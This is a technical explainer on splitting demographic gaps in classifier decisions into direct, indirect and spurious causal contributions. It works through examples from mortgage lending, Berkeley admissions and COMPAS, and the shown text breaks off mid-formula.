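# Splitting a group gap in classifier decisions into contributions from causal paths

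## Group gaps in classifier decisions and the causal paths behind them

A classifier is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a label, such as approve or refuse, high risk or low risk. Lenders, courts and employers use classifiers to make or guide decisions about people, and the rate of favourable labels often differs between demographic groups. Write A for the sensitive attribute (race or sex, say), with 1 for the favoured group and 0 for the other, and Ŷ for the classifier's prediction, with 1 for the favourable label. The gap is then

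P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0).

Papers also call this quantity the total variation, the disparity or the demographic parity difference. You can compute it by subtraction from the decisions and the group labels, but this gives only the size of the gap. Causal decomposition tries to explain how the gap arises by dividing it among the paths connecting A to Ŷ.

Mortgage lending shows why it matters which causal paths produce a gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that US lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants in 2018 and 2019. Most applications pass through automated underwriting software, which recommends for or against approval based on factors such as credit history, debts and reserves, and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. If every lender had followed the software's recommendations, a gap of about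 9 percentage points would have remained. Part of the lenders' gap might come from underwriters treating similar applications differently, and part from differences in the applications, since Black applicants' average credit score was about 40 points lower. Among applicants with similar credit scores, debts and loans, the gap in lender denials was 2 percentage points.

The remaining gap is larger in other data. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, studied more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024 and found a gap of 7.8 points after controls. They used public records, whereas Bhutta and colleagues had confidential data with credit scores, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Neither comparison is a causal decomposition, because each adjusts for what is in the applicants' files without explaining how the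 files came to differ.

Different processes can produce the same gap. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with a stylised version of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in which men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. In one scenario, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. The university ignores applicants' sex, but the difference in where they apply produces the 14-point gap. In the other scenario, men and women apply in the same proportions as before, but the university ignores the department and decides on sex alone, admitting 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is again 14 points, so data on sex and admission alone cannot show whether a university used sex in its decisions.

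### Causal graphs and their paths

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first may, but need not, directly affect the second. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one because it rules out a direct effect, so a graph's assumptions lie mostly in its missing arrows.

A path is any chain of arrows linking A to Ŷ, whichever way the arrows point. On a causal path, they all point from A toward Ŷ. If group membership affects savings and savings affect the lender's prediction, then A → savings → Ŷ is a causal path and savings are a mediator. A back-door path starts with an arrow into A, as in A ← Z → Ŷ. Here Z is a confounder, a variable that is associated with A but not caused by it, and that affects the prediction. This path creates an association between group and prediction, even though changing the group would not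 change the prediction through it.

A group gap can arise entirely through back-door paths. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a company that hires on education alone, in a society where more education makes people less religious. The hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ by 100 percentage points, yet no applicant's religion affects the decision, directly or indirectly. All the measures of causal effect they tried on this example were zero.

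A path carries no association if it contains a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into, such as credit score in A → credit score ← past illness. Group and past illness both affect the score but can be unrelated to each other. That changes when an analyst looks only at people with the same score. If being in group 0 and having been ill both lower scores, a low scorer from group 1 is more likely to have been ill than one from group 0, so the comparison creates an association that is absent in the population. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, call a path without a collider active and point out that any non-zero gap must come from active paths between A and Ŷ. These include back-door paths, so the contributions of the causal paths alone do not generally add up to the gap.

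### Interventions and counterfactuals

A graph shows where effects may run but not how large they are or what form they take. To specify these, the literature uses the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It gives each variable an equation that computes the variable from its direct causes in the graph and a background term representing everything outside the model. An intervention on A, written do(A=1), replaces the equation for A with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual for one person is the result of intervening to set A to the other value, keeping that person's background terms fixed, and solving the equations again.

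The Berkeley example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose each applicant has two background numbers between 0 and 1. A lower first number means a stronger leaning towards science, and a lower second number means a better impression at interview. In the university that ignores sex, a woman applies to science if her first number is below 0.5, and a man if his is below 0.7. The university admits science applicants whose second number is below 0.8 and arts applicants whose second number is below 0.1. A woman with the numbers 0.6 and 0.3 therefore applies to arts and is rejected. Had she been a man with the same numbers, she would have applied to science, since 0.6 is below 0.7, and been admitted, since 0.3 is below 0.8.

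In the university that looks only at sex, the bar for the second number is 0.10 for women and 0.24 for men. The same applicant fails as a woman and would also have failed as a man. The two models therefore give the same gap but different answers about what would have happened to her. Admissions records can't show which answer is right, because nobody applies both as a man and as a woman. A counterfactual claim always rests partly on assumptions about the equations.

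### The standard fairness model

Drawing a full graph means taking a position on every pair of variables, which is a lot to ask with thirty columns of data. Most work on this subject therefore uses a template with four blocks, to which Zhang and Bareinboim gave the name "standard fairness model". The blocks are the attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators M and an end point, which may be the recorded outcome Y or the prediction Ŷ. A and Z may be associated because Z affects A or because some unrecorded common cause affects both, but the template rules out an arrow from A to Z. The arrows are

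Z → M, Z → Ŷ, A → M, A → Ŷ, M → Ŷ.

Each route from A to the end point then falls under one of three headings.

| Part of the gap | Paths |
|---|---|
| Direct | A → Ŷ |
| Indirect | A → M → Ŷ |
| Spurious | from A back to Z, then Z → Ŷ or Z → M → Ŷ |

Z and M can each contain any number of variables, and the analyst does not have to specify how the variables within a block affect one another. Plečko and Bareinboim apply the template to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people in the criminal justice system for their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, the tool was 9 percentage points more likely to class non-White people as high-risk than White people. Race is A. Age and sex go into Z because race does not cause them, though they may differ between racial groups. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge go into M.

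The template assumes that, apart from the link between A and Z, no hidden common cause connects one block to another. It implies no independence between the four blocks, so it can fit any data on them, as Zhang and Bareinboim note when they explain the name. They meant this as a mark of generality, but it also means that the data can never show the template to be wrong. The template is still in use. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) adopts it unchanged to study language models.

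### When the end point is a prediction

Causal diagrams often put Y and Ŷ in the same position, which makes them easy to confuse. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give them separate places in the graph. The separation matters because Y is an event in the world, such as repayment or rearrest, while Ŷ is the output of a function that somebody wrote or trained. In a structural causal model, the equation for Ŷ is the classifier itself (*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, 2020), whereas the equation for Y is unknown.

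A prediction Ŷ can even have different causes from the outcome Y. Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, consider a model that predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. In an ordinary medical graph, the prescription has no effect on the symptom, so an analyst who used that graph for the model would conclude that changing the prescription would not change the prediction. But the prescription is an input to the model, so changing it may well change the prediction. Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction*, similarly observe that good predictors of Y include its effects as well as its causes, and that all of them become causes of Ŷ once a model uses them. They keep the graph of the world unchanged and add Ŷ as a new node, with an arrow from each input.

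Chen and Bhatia derive two constraints on such a graph. The prediction cannot cause its own inputs, and a hidden variable can affect the prediction only through those inputs. Suppose family wealth raises both an applicant's savings and her chance of repaying, but the lender has no record of it. An analyst who decomposes the gap in repayment will attribute some of wealth's effect to savings. Because of the second constraint, an analyst who decomposes the gap in predictions avoids this error for the step from savings to the prediction Ŷ, since wealth can affect Ŷ only by changing an input. A tester can also study that step by experiment, entering a different savings figure into the program without changing anyone's actual savings. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show that computing the effect of changing inputs this way requires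 no causal knowledge beyond the fact that inputs cause outputs.

The protection covers only the last arrow of each path. Hidden common causes can still distort estimates of whether, and how much, A affects savings. The protection also requires the complete list of inputs, which Bhutta and colleagues did not have in their mortgage study. They describe the underwriting software as a deterministic function of risk factors, some of which were missing from their data. Among applicants alike on every factor they could see, the software was still 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black applicant than a White one. Because the software does not receive race, they conclude that the remaining gap reflects the missing factors, such as cash reserves. An analyst who did not know how the software works could easily have drawn an arrow from race to the recommendation and attributed the 1.5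 points to it.

The meaning of the direct arrow also depends on whether it ends at a classifier's decision or a recorded outcome. For a classifier, A → Ŷ means that A is an input and affects the output; if A is not an input, there is no such arrow. For a recorded outcome, A → Y represents every causal path from A to Y that does not pass through the chosen mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyzes census data in which women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and attributes about 16 of those points to the direct effect of sex. But sex affects income through people's decisions about pay, hours and the terms of promotion. If the dataset recorded more of these, some of the 16 points would move from the direct arrow to the indirect paths.

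### Tracing paths in a linear model

The oldest and simplest way to divide an association among paths comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright. In the 1920s, he labeled each arrow in a diagram with the amount by which the variable at its head changes when the variable at its tail increases by one unit. He then multiplied the numbers along each path and added up the products. This rule holds when every equation is linear, meaning that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an independent background term.

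Take a lender with one confounder and one mediator, each either 0 or 1. Let Z=1 for 60% of applicants in group 1 and 30% in group 0, and let

P(M=1) = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.5Z

P(Ŷ=1) = 0.1 + 0.05A + 0.4M + 0.2Z.

The link between A and Z is an association and has no coefficient, but the difference in average Z between the groups, 0.3, can be used in place of one. Four paths are active.

| Path | Product | Contribution |
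|---|---|---|
| A → Ŷ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A → M → Ŷ | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.08 |
| A – Z → Ŷ | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| A – Z → M → Ŷ | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Sum | | 0.25 |

The approval rates, calculated directly, are 0.51 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 0, so the gap is 0.25, as expected. The two causal paths account for 0.13 of it. Changing A itself would not remove the other 0.12. The same method gives the Berkeley figure, with a direct coefficient of zero and an indirect path contributing 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

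This division is uncontroversial once the coefficients are settled. Raising M adds 0.4 to the chance of approval whatever the applicant's group and the value of Z, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the changes or the group they are applied to. In a linear classifier, the final coefficients can be read directly because they are the model's weights, as Blöbaum and Shimizu note. In nonlinear models, the contributions no longer add up in this simple way.

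### The running example

The rival accounts of a path's contribution are easiest to compare on a single case, which must be one that Wright's rule does not already settle. Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, the applicant's group A and a binary mediator M, which is 1 if the applicant has savings above some fixed level. (The example is only meant to show the arithmetic. A US mortgage lender that used race in this way would be breaking the Fair Housing Act.) Let f(a,m) be the probability that the model approves an applicant with A=a and M=m.

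| | Approval if M=0 | Approval if M=1 | Share with M=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0 | f(0,0) = 0.2 | f(0,1) = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A=1 | f(1,0) = 0.3 | f(1,1) = 0.9 | 0.7 |

The approval rate in each group is the average of its two entries, weighted by how many applicants have savings:

A=0: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32

A=1: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72

The gap is 0.40. The example has no confounder and assumes that A and M share no hidden common cause, so there is no back-door path and the whole gap comes from the paths A → Ŷ and A → M → Ŷ. But savings add 0.3 to the chance of approval in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, so no one coefficient for the arrow from M to Ŷ can be multiplied along the path.

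## Contributions as counterfactual effects: direct, indirect and spurious parts

In 2001 Pearl proposed a definition of a path's contribution that works even when no single coefficient describes an arrow's effect, as in the running example. The contribution is the change in the approval rate when the attribute switches from 0 to 1 along that path but stays at 0 along every other path. Zhang and Bareinboim extended the idea from causal effects to whole gaps, including the part that comes through confounders, and Plečko and Bareinboim built a general theory of fairness measures on it.

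### Switching the attribute along one path

Switching A along a single path means giving different values of A to different equations in the model, even though nobody belongs to both groups at once. M(a) denotes the mediator values a person would have had in group a. Ŷ(a, M(a′)) denotes the prediction she would get if the classifier received a as her group while her mediators took the values M(a′). This is called a nested counterfactual. For instance, Ŷ(1, M(0)) is the prediction for an applicant whose group is entered as 1 in the lender's model but who has the savings she would have had in group 0. If a and a′ are equal, the result is the ordinary counterfactual prediction, Ŷ(a).

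Pearl's two definitions compare such predictions with the baseline in which A is 0 everywhere:

natural direct effect = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

natural indirect effect = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1).

In the running example, 40% of applicants would have savings if everyone were in group 0, and 70% if everyone were in group 1. The three approval rates are therefore

Ŷ(0): 0.32, group 0's actual rate

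Ŷ(1, M(0)): 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54

Ŷ(0, M(1)): 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41.

The natural direct effect is 0.22 and the natural indirect effect is 0.09.

The word "natural" distinguishes this effect from an older and simpler quantity, the controlled direct effect, which gives everyone the same mediator value before switching A. The controlled effect is 0.1 if nobody has savings and 0.4 if everybody does, and its definition doesn't determine which figure to report. The natural direct effect lets each applicant keep the savings she would have had in group 0, so it averages the two figures with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The natural approach also handles the indirect path, which the controlled approach cannot. An analyst can block the path through savings by holding savings fixed, but can't block the direct path this way because no variable lies on it. Pearl's definition blocks the direct path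 by holding fixed the value of A that the classifier receives.

The two natural effects add up to 0.31, although the whole gap of 0.40 is causal in this example. The missing 0.09 arises only when both switches are made. The effect of savings on the decision is 0.3 larger in group 1 than in group 0, and the share of applicants with savings is also 0.3 higher in group 1, which gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. To account for the full gap, we therefore have to make one switch after the other.

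### Comparing the groups as they are

Natural effects average over the whole population, whereas a gap compares two sets of people who may differ in ways that A did not cause. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore condition on the group. Their direct and indirect effects are the same differences as Pearl's, averaged only over people who actually belong to a given group. (Their paper calls these "counterfactual" effects, and later work calls them "x-specific".)

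Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in which the direct effect of sex depends on which applicants are considered. A startup's hiring rule favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the natural direct effect is zero, even though the rule uses sex in every case. But female applicants are younger on average, and they are 3.6 points less likely to be hired than if the company had treated them as men. Among younger applicants alone, the direct effect is the full 20 points. Men and women have equal overall hiring rates in this example, so the gap between those rates would not reveal the rule's use of sex either.

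Conditioning on the group also makes it possible to define the part of the gap that no causal path carries. Set A to 1 for everybody, let the mediators respond, and compare the two groups again:

P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A=0).

Both sides now have the same value of A in every equation. Any remaining difference must come from how the groups differed before A had any effect, for instance in age. This is the spurious effect, which is zero if no back-door path connects A to the prediction.

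### The causal explanation formula

Each of these pieces can start where the last one ended, so we can get from group 0's actual approval rate to group 1's by changing one thing at a time. The first two columns of figures below are for the running example and the earlier linear lender with a confounder.

| Approval rate | Running example | Lender with a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 0.32 | 0.26 |
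| Group 0, if the classifier received A=1 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Group 0, if the mediators had also responded to A=1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Group 1 as it is | 0.72 | 0.51 |

In symbols, the gap is

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0)

= [P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1 | A=0) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A=0)]

+ [P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A=0) − P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1 | A=0)]

+ [P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A=0)].

The brackets are the direct, indirect and spurious parts, in that order. The derivation assumes only that setting A to the value a person already has changes nothing. So for members of group 0, Ŷ(0) is the prediction they received, and likewise for Ŷ(1) in group 1. The intermediate rates then cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The identity holds for any form of the equations and any distribution of the background terms.

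In the running example, the direct, indirect and spurious parts are 0.22, 0.18 and 0. For the lender with a confounder they are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, the same as under Wright's rule. The sum of the direct and indirect parts is the amount by which group 0's approval rate would rise if the same people had been in group 1.

Zhang and Bareinboim call this result the causal explanation formula, and they write it with minus signs that can puzzle a reader at first:

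gap = DE(0→1 | A=0) − IE(1→0 | A=0) − SE(1→0).

The signs follow from a convention. An indirect effect starts from a state in which the classifier and the mediators respond to the same value of A, and then changes the mediators only. In the middle step of the table, the classifier already receives A=1. The matching start is therefore Ŷ(1), and the change sets the mediators back from M(1) to M(0). In the running example this lowers group 0's approval rate from 0.72 to 0.54, so the reverse indirect effect is −0.18, and subtracting it adds 0.18 to the gap. The spurious term runs backwards for the same reason. In a linear model the direction makes no difference, and the formula becomes a plain sum. In the running example it does matter: the forward indirect effect is 0.09, half the size. (An analyst who switched the mediators first would get 0.31 for the direct part and 0.09 for the indirect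 part.)

Zhang and Bareinboim also checked the formula on a logistic model, in which no path has a constant coefficient. At one setting of the decision threshold the gap was 0.352, made up of 0.231 spurious, 0.075 direct and 0.046 indirect. (One line of the paper swaps the spurious and indirect figures, but its other results fit only this reading.)

### Estimating the parts from data

The formula is an identity between counterfactual quantities, most of which do not appear in any dataset. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, we can replace them with ordinary conditional probabilities. For example, we can use people in group 1 with confounder values z to infer what mediators people in group 0 with the same z would have had in group 1. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the three parts then equal the following sums over all values of z and m.

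Direct: Σ [P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, m, z) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, m, z)] × P(m | A=0, z) × P(z | A=0)

Indirect: Σ P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, m, z) × [P(m | A=1, z) − P(m | A=0, z)] × P(z | A=0)

Spurious: Σ P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, m, z) × P(m | A=1, z) × [P(z | A=1) − P(z | A=0)]

Each line compares the groups in one respect and holds everything else fixed. The direct line compares approval rates across groups for people with the same mediators and confounders, and averages the differences over the cases in group 0. The indirect line keeps group 1's approval rule and measures how much approvals change when people with the same confounders have group 1's mediators instead of group 0's. The spurious line keeps group 1's approval rule and mediators and changes only the mix of confounders.

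Any method of estimating conditional probabilities can be used, from counting to neural networks. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows inside the confounder and mediator blocks, which the template does not specify, do not affect the answer. In general, the template is not enough to determine effects on a single person.

The direct part of a classifier's gap is much easier to compute than it looks from these formulas. It uses the mediators and confounders that applicants in group 0 actually have, so an analyst with access to the program can run each of their files through it twice, once unchanged and once with the group field changed, and average the differences. The rest of the gap is indirect or spurious, and the analyst needs causal assumptions only to separate those two.

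Mahajan's paper *CausalFairnessInAction*, on the Amazon software library of the same name, applies the split to logistic regressions trained on two public datasets. One regression predicts whether a person in census data earns more than $50,000, and the other predicts reoffending from the Broward County records behind the COMPAS debate. The direct and indirect figures are averages over the two orders of switching, and the rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

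| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income: men minus women | 0.203 | 0.165 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Reoffending: Black minus White defendants | 0.326 | 0.154 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| Reoffending: Black men minus White women | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.081 | 0.027 |

Mahajan interprets the direct effect on income as the effect of having the social identity of a woman. For a classifier, the direct effect is only how much the model's output changes when the entry for sex changes and the other inputs stay the same. The spurious part of the racial gap in reoffending comes from age and sex. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also found a spurious effect that raises the COMPAS scores of African-American defendants. Their method allows for hidden common causes and returns a range of possible values.

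The last row shows how much the labels depend on what the analyst counts as the attribute. Sex is a confounder when the comparison is by race alone, but it is part of A when the comparison is between Black men and White women, so its influence on the model moves from the spurious column to the direct one.

### What the gap alone conceals

Two simulations by Zhang and Bareinboim show what the formula adds to older measures. In the first, which simulated 5,000 applicants to the company that hires on education alone, they attributed the whole gap between believers and non-believers to the spurious part and nothing to the direct and indirect parts. The total effect, the natural direct and indirect effects and the controlled direct effect were all within 0.02 of zero, so they leave the gap unexplained.

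One other measure, quantitative input influence, was −0.33. It compares the actual decisions with those that would result from shuffling the attribute independently of the other inputs. The paper lists this value among the zeros, and one of its proofs gives exactly zero for such a case, so the figure is probably an error.

The example supports the definitions better than it supports the estimation formulas. In the simulated society, education completely determines religion. Everyone with little education is a believer, and no one else is. A company that hired only non-believers and ignored education would have produced identical records. To compute the spurious part, an analyst needs the hiring rate of non-believers with little education, but the society has no such people. The analyst could not tell from past decisions, however many, which of the two companies was in court. Someone able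 to submit test applications could find out with a single application from a non-believer with little education.

In the other simulation, the model gives the label 1 to about 90% of each group, and the measured gap was only 0.009. A hidden cause drives the attribute, the confounder and the mediator, so the formulas above do not apply, and Zhang and Bareinboim estimated the effects from simulated experiments. Switching A along the direct path alone, or through the mediator alone, cut the rate from about 0.9 to about 0.1. Switching it along both paths brought the rate back to 0.9, because each switch flips the label and two flips cancel. The direct part is therefore about −0.8 and the indirect part about +0.8.

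The same cancellation can occur in ordinary settings. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that pays staff by performance, where women perform one unit better than men on average and a biased executive adds one unit to every man's salary. Average pay is equal. Each woman also earns what she would have earned as a man, because she would have performed one unit worse but received the executive's extra unit of pay. The company therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness, a criterion Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, which requires that a person's result would have been the same had the attribute been different. Separating the paths gives a direct part of +1 and an indirect part of −1.

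### The case for defining contributions this way

Plečko and Bareinboim argue for the approach by listing requirements for a good set of measures and showing that these measures meet them. One requirement is that the parts account for the gap, so that there is no gap if all of them are zero. Another, which they call admissibility, is that each part is zero whenever there are no paths of its kind.

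The direct part meets this second requirement because, if the classifier does not use A, Ŷ(1, M(0)) and Ŷ(0) are equal for every person, and so are their averages. A nonzero direct part therefore proves, given the assumptions, that the decision rule uses A. The gap does not meet the requirement, since in the Berkeley example it was 14 points at the university that ignored sex. The total effect does not meet it either, because it mixes the direct and indirect paths.

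A direct part of zero does not prove that the classifier ignores A, because opposite effects on different people can cancel, as they did at the startup. Their third requirement, which they call power, is therefore to prefer, among the measures that pass the other tests, those that miss fewer such cases. All the effects in this section are averages of differences for individual people, and they differ only in which people the average covers. Narrowing the average from the population to one group, and then to people of one age within that group, leaves less room for cancellation. The last requirement, that the available data and assumptions determine the measures, limits how far the average can be narrowed.

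The approach also fits how people argue about discrimination. In US law, a claim of disparate treatment depends on whether a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared better, which means changing the attribute while keeping the rest of the file the same. A claim of disparate impact concerns a neutral rule with unequal results, which an employer may defend by showing that the rule serves a business need. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that weighing this defence requires knowing how much of the gap runs through factors the employer can justify, which a measure of association alone cannot show.

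This is a strong case for measuring paths by switching them, but it does not determine the size of each part, because admissibility concerns only when a part must be zero. In the running example, the 0.22/0.18 and 0.31/0.09 splits both satisfy admissibility.

### Effects along single paths

The split into direct, indirect and spurious parts groups all mediators together, which is too coarse when people accept some mediators and object to others. Pearl's idea extends to any chosen set of causal paths. The path-specific effect is the approval rate when every variable responds to A=1 along the chosen paths and to A=0 along all others, minus the approval rate when A is 0 everywhere. This is the natural direct effect when the set contains only the direct arrow, and the natural indirect effect when it contains every path through a mediator.

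Suppose a lender ignores the applicant's group but uses savings, M, and neighbourhood, N. Let N=1, a wealthy neighbourhood, for 70% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and let

P(M=1) = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.4N

P(Ŷ=1) = 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.2N.

Living in a wealthy neighbourhood thus makes it easier to save. There are three causal paths. Since the equations are linear, each effect is a product of coefficients, and the coefficient from A to N is the 0.5 difference in neighbourhood.

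| Path | Product | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → Ŷ | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| A → N → Ŷ | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| A → N → M → Ŷ | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

A regulator who accepts lending decisions based on savings but not on neighbourhood must decide whether the last path, which passes through both, is fair. If she objects only to the lender's use of neighbourhood, the unfair effect is 0.10. If she also objects to neighbourhood's effect on savings, it is 0.16. Judging each variable separately would not settle this, because the same variable lies on paths she may judge differently.

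Computing the effect of A → N → M → Ŷ alone requires setting the neighbourhood to its group 1 value where it affects savings and to its group 0 value where it affects the lender's decision. The same person then has two neighbourhoods at once. This causes no problem in a linear model, but in other models data cannot always determine such an effect, even when the graph is known.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) defined discrimination as a nonzero path-specific effect along paths that the user marks as impermissible. Their method fits a model as close to the data as possible while keeping this effect within a narrow band around zero. Chiappa (2019) applied the idea to individual decisions, defining a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had her attribute been different along the unfair paths only. At Berkeley, for example, one might regard the direct path from sex to admission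 as unfair and the path through choice of department as fair. Chiappa's method corrects the variables on unfair paths and keeps the information carried by fair paths. Rho and colleagues group this work with the explanation formula, as another way to measure the mechanisms that carry discrimination.

Neither method requires the effects of all paths to add up to the gap. The user needs to compute only the effect of the paths she objects to. She must still adjust for confounding, but she doesn't have to measure its contribution to the gap. She also avoids having to decide how to divide an effect that arises from several paths together. However, she still needs a baseline. In the running example, suppose that only the direct arrow is unfair. Its effect is 0.22 if applicants have the savings of group 0 and 0.31 if they have those of group 1, so a limit on the unfair effect must specify which of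 the two it applies to.

### Splitting the spurious part by confounder

Path-specific effects divide the causal part of a gap but not the spurious part, which can be large. In the reoffending example above, it was a third of the racial gap. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) presented the first general method for dividing the spurious part among confounders without assuming linear equations.

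They start from the difference between observing a group and assigning it:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) − P(Ŷ(a) = 1).

The first rate describes the people who are in group a. The second describes the whole population if everyone were in group a. Both use the same value of A throughout, so the two rates differ only because group a has its own mix of confounders. The method changes that mix into the population's mix one confounder at a time. With two confounders, Z₁ and Z₂, it computes three rates, each a sum over all values z₁ and z₂:

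Σ P(Ŷ=1 | a, z₁, z₂) × P(z₂ | z₁, a) × P(z₁ | a)

Σ P(Ŷ=1 | a, z₁, z₂) × P(z₂ | z₁, a) × P(z₁)

Σ P(Ŷ=1 | a, z₁, z₂) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₁)

The step from the first line to the second replaces the group's distribution of Z₁ with the population's, and the drop in the rate is the contribution of Z₁. The next step does the same for Z₂ among people with the same Z₁. As in the explanation formula, the intermediate rate cancels, so the contributions add up exactly. Strictly speaking, the contributions belong to the background terms behind the confounders. If Z₁ affects Z₂, whatever Z₁ passes on through Z₂ counts towards Z₁. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that the data determine each contribution if confounders come before the variables they affect, and show with a counterexample that other orders can fail. They also extend the method to cases where a hidden common cause links a confounder to the attribute,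 but the data then determine the contributions only under further conditions.

In a test of the method on the COMPAS data, with sex and age as the confounders, White defendants were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be classed as high-risk than all defendants would have been with race set to White. Age accounted for 2.2 points of this gap, or about 85%, and sex for 0.4. The 95% intervals were plus or minus 0.4 points for age and 0.2 for sex, narrow enough to separate the two.

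These figures compare one group with the whole population, whereas the spurious part of the explanation formula compares the two groups with each other. When there are only two groups, the comparison with the population equals the comparison between groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population. The same factor applies to each confounder's contribution, so age accounts for about 85% of the spurious part on either measure. Someone who thinks a risk score may use age but not sex would object to only about 15% of the spurious part.

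## Separating the gap a classifier inherits from the gap it adds

A classifier learns from records of past decisions or events, which often already show a gap between groups. The classifier's own gap can be larger or smaller. Plecko and Bareinboim give an extreme example, a company that automates its hiring. When people made the decisions, the company hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The new system's only input is the applicant's sex, so its best estimate of the chance of being hired under the old process is 0.49 for a woman and 0.51 for a man. It hires everyone whose estimate is at least one half, so it rejects every woman and hires every man, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

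The records account for 2 of the 100 points, and the cut at one half accounts for the other 98. By the usual standard of accuracy, no rule based on sex does better than the cut. It hires all the men and none of the women, which matches what the old process would have done for 51% of applicants. The company could instead hire at random, with a 49% chance for each woman and a 51% chance for each man. That would keep the gap at 2 points but match the old process 50.02% of the time, about one percentage point less often than the cut.

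### The margin complement

Many classifiers work in these two stages. They compute a score S between 0 and 1, then return Ŷ=1 if the score reaches a threshold t. Plecko and Bareinboim call the decision minus the score the margin complement. They write it as M, but since M stands for the mediators here, call it R:

R = Ŷ − S.

In the hiring example, R is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for a woman and 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for a man. The difference is 0.98, the 98 points that the cut added.

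By definition, Ŷ = S + R for every person. This is also true in any counterfactual, because changing an applicant's group or mediators changes her score, and the new score determines both the new decision and the new R. Every approval rate in the causal explanation formula is therefore an average score plus an average margin complement. Subtracting one rate from the next gives Plecko and Bareinboim's first theorem:

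gap in Ŷ = [direct(S) + direct(R)] + [indirect(S) + indirect(R)] + [spurious(S) + spurious(R)].

Here direct(S) is the direct part computed for the score instead of the decision. The other terms are defined in the same way, with signs chosen so that all the terms add. The threshold's contribution can be negative. For example, if the company hired everyone with an estimate of at least 0.48, it would hire all applicants and the gap would be zero. The score would still contribute 2 points to the gap, and the threshold would contribute −2.

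### What an optimal score inherits

Their second theorem connects the score to the records. If the score is optimal, its direct, indirect and spurious parts equal those of the recorded outcome Y. The estimation formulas for the three parts show why. They use the end point only through its average for people with given values of A, M and Z, and the optimal score is exactly that average for Y:

S = P(Y=1 | A, M, Z).

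The formulas therefore give the same numbers for S as for Y. Each path's contribution to the gap in decisions is its contribution to the gap in recorded outcomes plus whatever the threshold adds.

"Optimal" means that no other function of A, M and Z has a smaller average squared error. A model meets this condition only if it receives the attribute and every mediator and confounder in the graph, learns the probabilities exactly, and scores people who resemble those in the records. A lender's model that omits race to comply with the law is not optimal if race helps to predict repayment.

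The theorem also assumes the standard fairness model, which rules out hidden common causes of the mediators and the outcome. In the earlier case, family wealth, which the lender has no record of, raises both savings and the chance of repaying. Suppose also that being in group 1 raises savings, but that neither group nor savings affects repayment. Savings are then a collider, so among applicants with equal savings, those from group 1 will usually be less likely to come from wealthy families. An optimal score will therefore be lower for them. Group then has a direct effect on the score but not on the outcome, and an analyst who relied on the theorem would wrongly call that effect inherited.

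Even when the assumptions hold, an inherited difference may be unjust. The outcome in the hiring example is a record of human decisions, so the 2 points could come from discrimination.

### How a threshold enlarges or removes an effect

Plecko and Bareinboim extend the example with a mediator, whether the applicant has a PhD. The score is

S = 0.1 + αA + βM,

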